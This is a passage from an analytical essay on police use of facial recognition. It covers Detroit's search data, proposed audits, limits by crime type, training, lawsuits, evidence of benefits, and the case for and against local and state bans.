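Detroit's police department publishes weekly figures on how many searches it ran, the crimes involved, the results, and the race and sex of the people in the pictures. All nine searches in 2025 were for Black males. The figures show who is exposed to the technology, but not what happened to the one person whose name became a lead. The report of no violations also comes from the department itself.

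Outsiders may struggle to check the figures. BridgeDetroit asked the Michigan State Police how many searches it had run for Detroit between 2020 and 2026. The state police quoted $1,000 to produce the records, and the journalists narrowed their request.

Several proposals in Congress would require outside scrutiny. According to a summary from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, the Facial Recognition Act of 2022 would have required regular audits and annual independent testing of police systems, and suspended agencies that failed the audits. Every six months, it would also have cleared arrest-photo galleries of pictures of minors and of people who were acquitted or released without charge. This would protect those people directly, because software cannot falsely match someone who isn't in the gallery. A version introduced in 2025 would cut a federal grant by 15 percent for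 states and local governments that failed to comply.

An audit is most valuable if it follows matches to their outcome. Laboratory tests already measure how often software is wrong on sample pictures, but they cannot measure how many real matches led to an arrest, how many of those arrests were based on the match alone, or how many people were later cleared. An annual audit of arrests could have caught the Reno police's habit of accepting casino matches as identification.

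### Serious crimes, training and lawsuits

Limiting which crimes justify a search may prevent more wrongful arrests than expected, because many of the known cases began with a property crime. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over a watch theft, and Angela Lipps and Kimberlee Williams were jailed over bank frauds. Osorio's case concerned a cheque, Randal Quran Reid's concerned thefts, and Richardson's concerned a stolen car. A rule that reserved searches for violent crime would have protected all six, but not Woodruff or Gatlin, whose cases concerned a carjacking and an assault.

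More thieves and fraudsters would escape as a result, including some whom a search would have identified correctly. I find that easier to accept for a small theft than for a series of large frauds. The theft of a few watches does not justify much risk of jailing an innocent person, while a fraud can ruin its victims. But bank frauds tend to leave account and phone records that police can follow without a face search.

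Training would have addressed a gap in Fargo, where police had neither a policy nor in-house instruction. The Detroit settlement requires all officers to learn its rules and requires investigators who use facial recognition to get more detailed training on the technology's risks. Training in face comparison has had disappointing results, but it is much easier to teach an officer that a lineup doesn't corroborate a match. Kilmer's department had warned him in writing, however, and he disregarded the policy, so a course probably would not have helped.

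Lawsuits can force changes that a department would not make on its own. Williams's suit produced the strictest rules described here, but only more than four years after his arrest. Payouts alone are probably a weak deterrent. Detroit paid Williams $300,000, about an eighth of the $2.37 million that the department had spent on facial recognition. Many wrongly arrested people will get nothing, because qualified immunity or a valid warrant protects the officer, as happened to Woodruff. A bill in Illinois would create its own right to sue, which could avoid some of these obstacles.

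### What do police gain?

Police say facial recognition identifies offenders they would otherwise miss, or finds them faster. The Michigan State Police argues on its website that a ban would force examiners to analyse images by hand and make investigations long and costly. Tom Weitzel, a retired police chief in Illinois, calls it one of the most important investigative tools, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois bill would bar police use of facial recognition, biometric surveillance*.

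The published numbers give some support to the case against a ban. The New York City Police Department received 9,850 search requests in 2019 and reported 2,510 possible matches, including matches in 68 murder cases and 66 rape cases. Live facial recognition cameras in London led to 962 arrests in a year. If even half of the New York matches were correct and useful, a ban would have harmed victims.

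A possible match does not mean the case was solved. To measure the benefit of facial recognition, a researcher would need to know how many of the cases with a possible match detectives would have solved anyway, and how long that would have taken. Police rarely publish enough data to work this out. Detroit's police have been unusually open about their searches, but even they cannot say how many led to a conviction.

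*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of the technology's effect on crime, compared 268 cities over time, using data from 1997 to 2020. It found lower rates of violent crime and homicide where police had adopted facial recognition, without larger racial disparities in arrests for violence.

This evidence is encouraging for the police, but I would not put much weight on it yet. Cities choose when to adopt facial recognition, and a city that buys it may also be hiring analysts, installing cameras or reorganising its detectives. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences, but not for those they have no data on. The data also stop before most of the recent improvement in the software.

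Detroit's police almost stopped running facial recognition searches between 2023 and 2025, and murders in the city fell. This suggests that losing 90 searches a year had no noticeable effect on murders, but it does not show that facial recognition was useless, because murders fell across the United States in the same period. The effect could be larger in a city that runs thousands of searches.

### Should police be allowed to search faces at all?

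San Francisco, Boston and Portland, Oregon, have passed laws against police or city use of facial recognition, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Mills (2026) reports in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* that members of the US Congress reintroduced a bill in September 2026 that would stop federal agencies from acquiring such systems and make some state grants conditional on similar bans.

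The main argument for a ban is that the other safeguards have mostly failed when people were in a hurry or didn't care. Under a ban, nobody has to judge what counts as independent evidence. A ban also addresses harms that don't depend on wrong matches. The ACLU of Illinois, for example, worries that people will stay away from protests or places of worship if police can identify everybody there, a problem that better software makes worse.

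Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer in Michigan, welcomes the fall in Detroit's searches but thinks there should be none, because he says studies have shown the technology to be unreliable, especially for darker skin. That criticism is out of date for the best current software used with clear pictures, but it is a much stronger argument against searching with blurred images and against departments that run old software at a loose threshold.

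Police can also get around a local ban by asking a neighbouring agency to run the search. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin had done this. The known wrongful arrests show how easily this can happen. Another agency ran the search that led police to Dillon, and Lipps's picture came from police in the next town. A ban in Jacksonville Beach would have protected Dillon only if it had also covered requests to other agencies.

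The Illinois bill would prohibit police from requesting or using biometric identification, and from making agreements with other agencies or companies to do it for them. It would also stop the state from running face searches of driving licence photographs, except to check the identity of applicants for a mobile licence or identity card. People could sue over violations. A detective might still receive a name from a bank investigator without asking for one, as happened in Kimberlee Williams's case. The bill is also very broad, covering fingerprints and iris scans, with exceptions for purposes such as forensic evidence from crime scenes.

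Bans don't always last. New Orleans prohibited facial recognition in 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, when murders were rising. Virginia's legislature nearly banned local police from using it in 2021, then relaxed the restriction a year later. A rule that still allows the most useful searches may be more likely to survive a rise in crime.

Regulated use is better than a ban if police obey a rule like Detroit's, because it keeps correct leads in murder cases while stopping police from going straight from a match to a warrant. In Detroit, the rule now differs little from a ban in practice. The department got one lead from facial recognition in 2025, and nobody has reported whether it solved a crime. The choice matters far more where police run thousands of searches a year, and no department that runs that many has yet shown that it can follow Detroit's rule.
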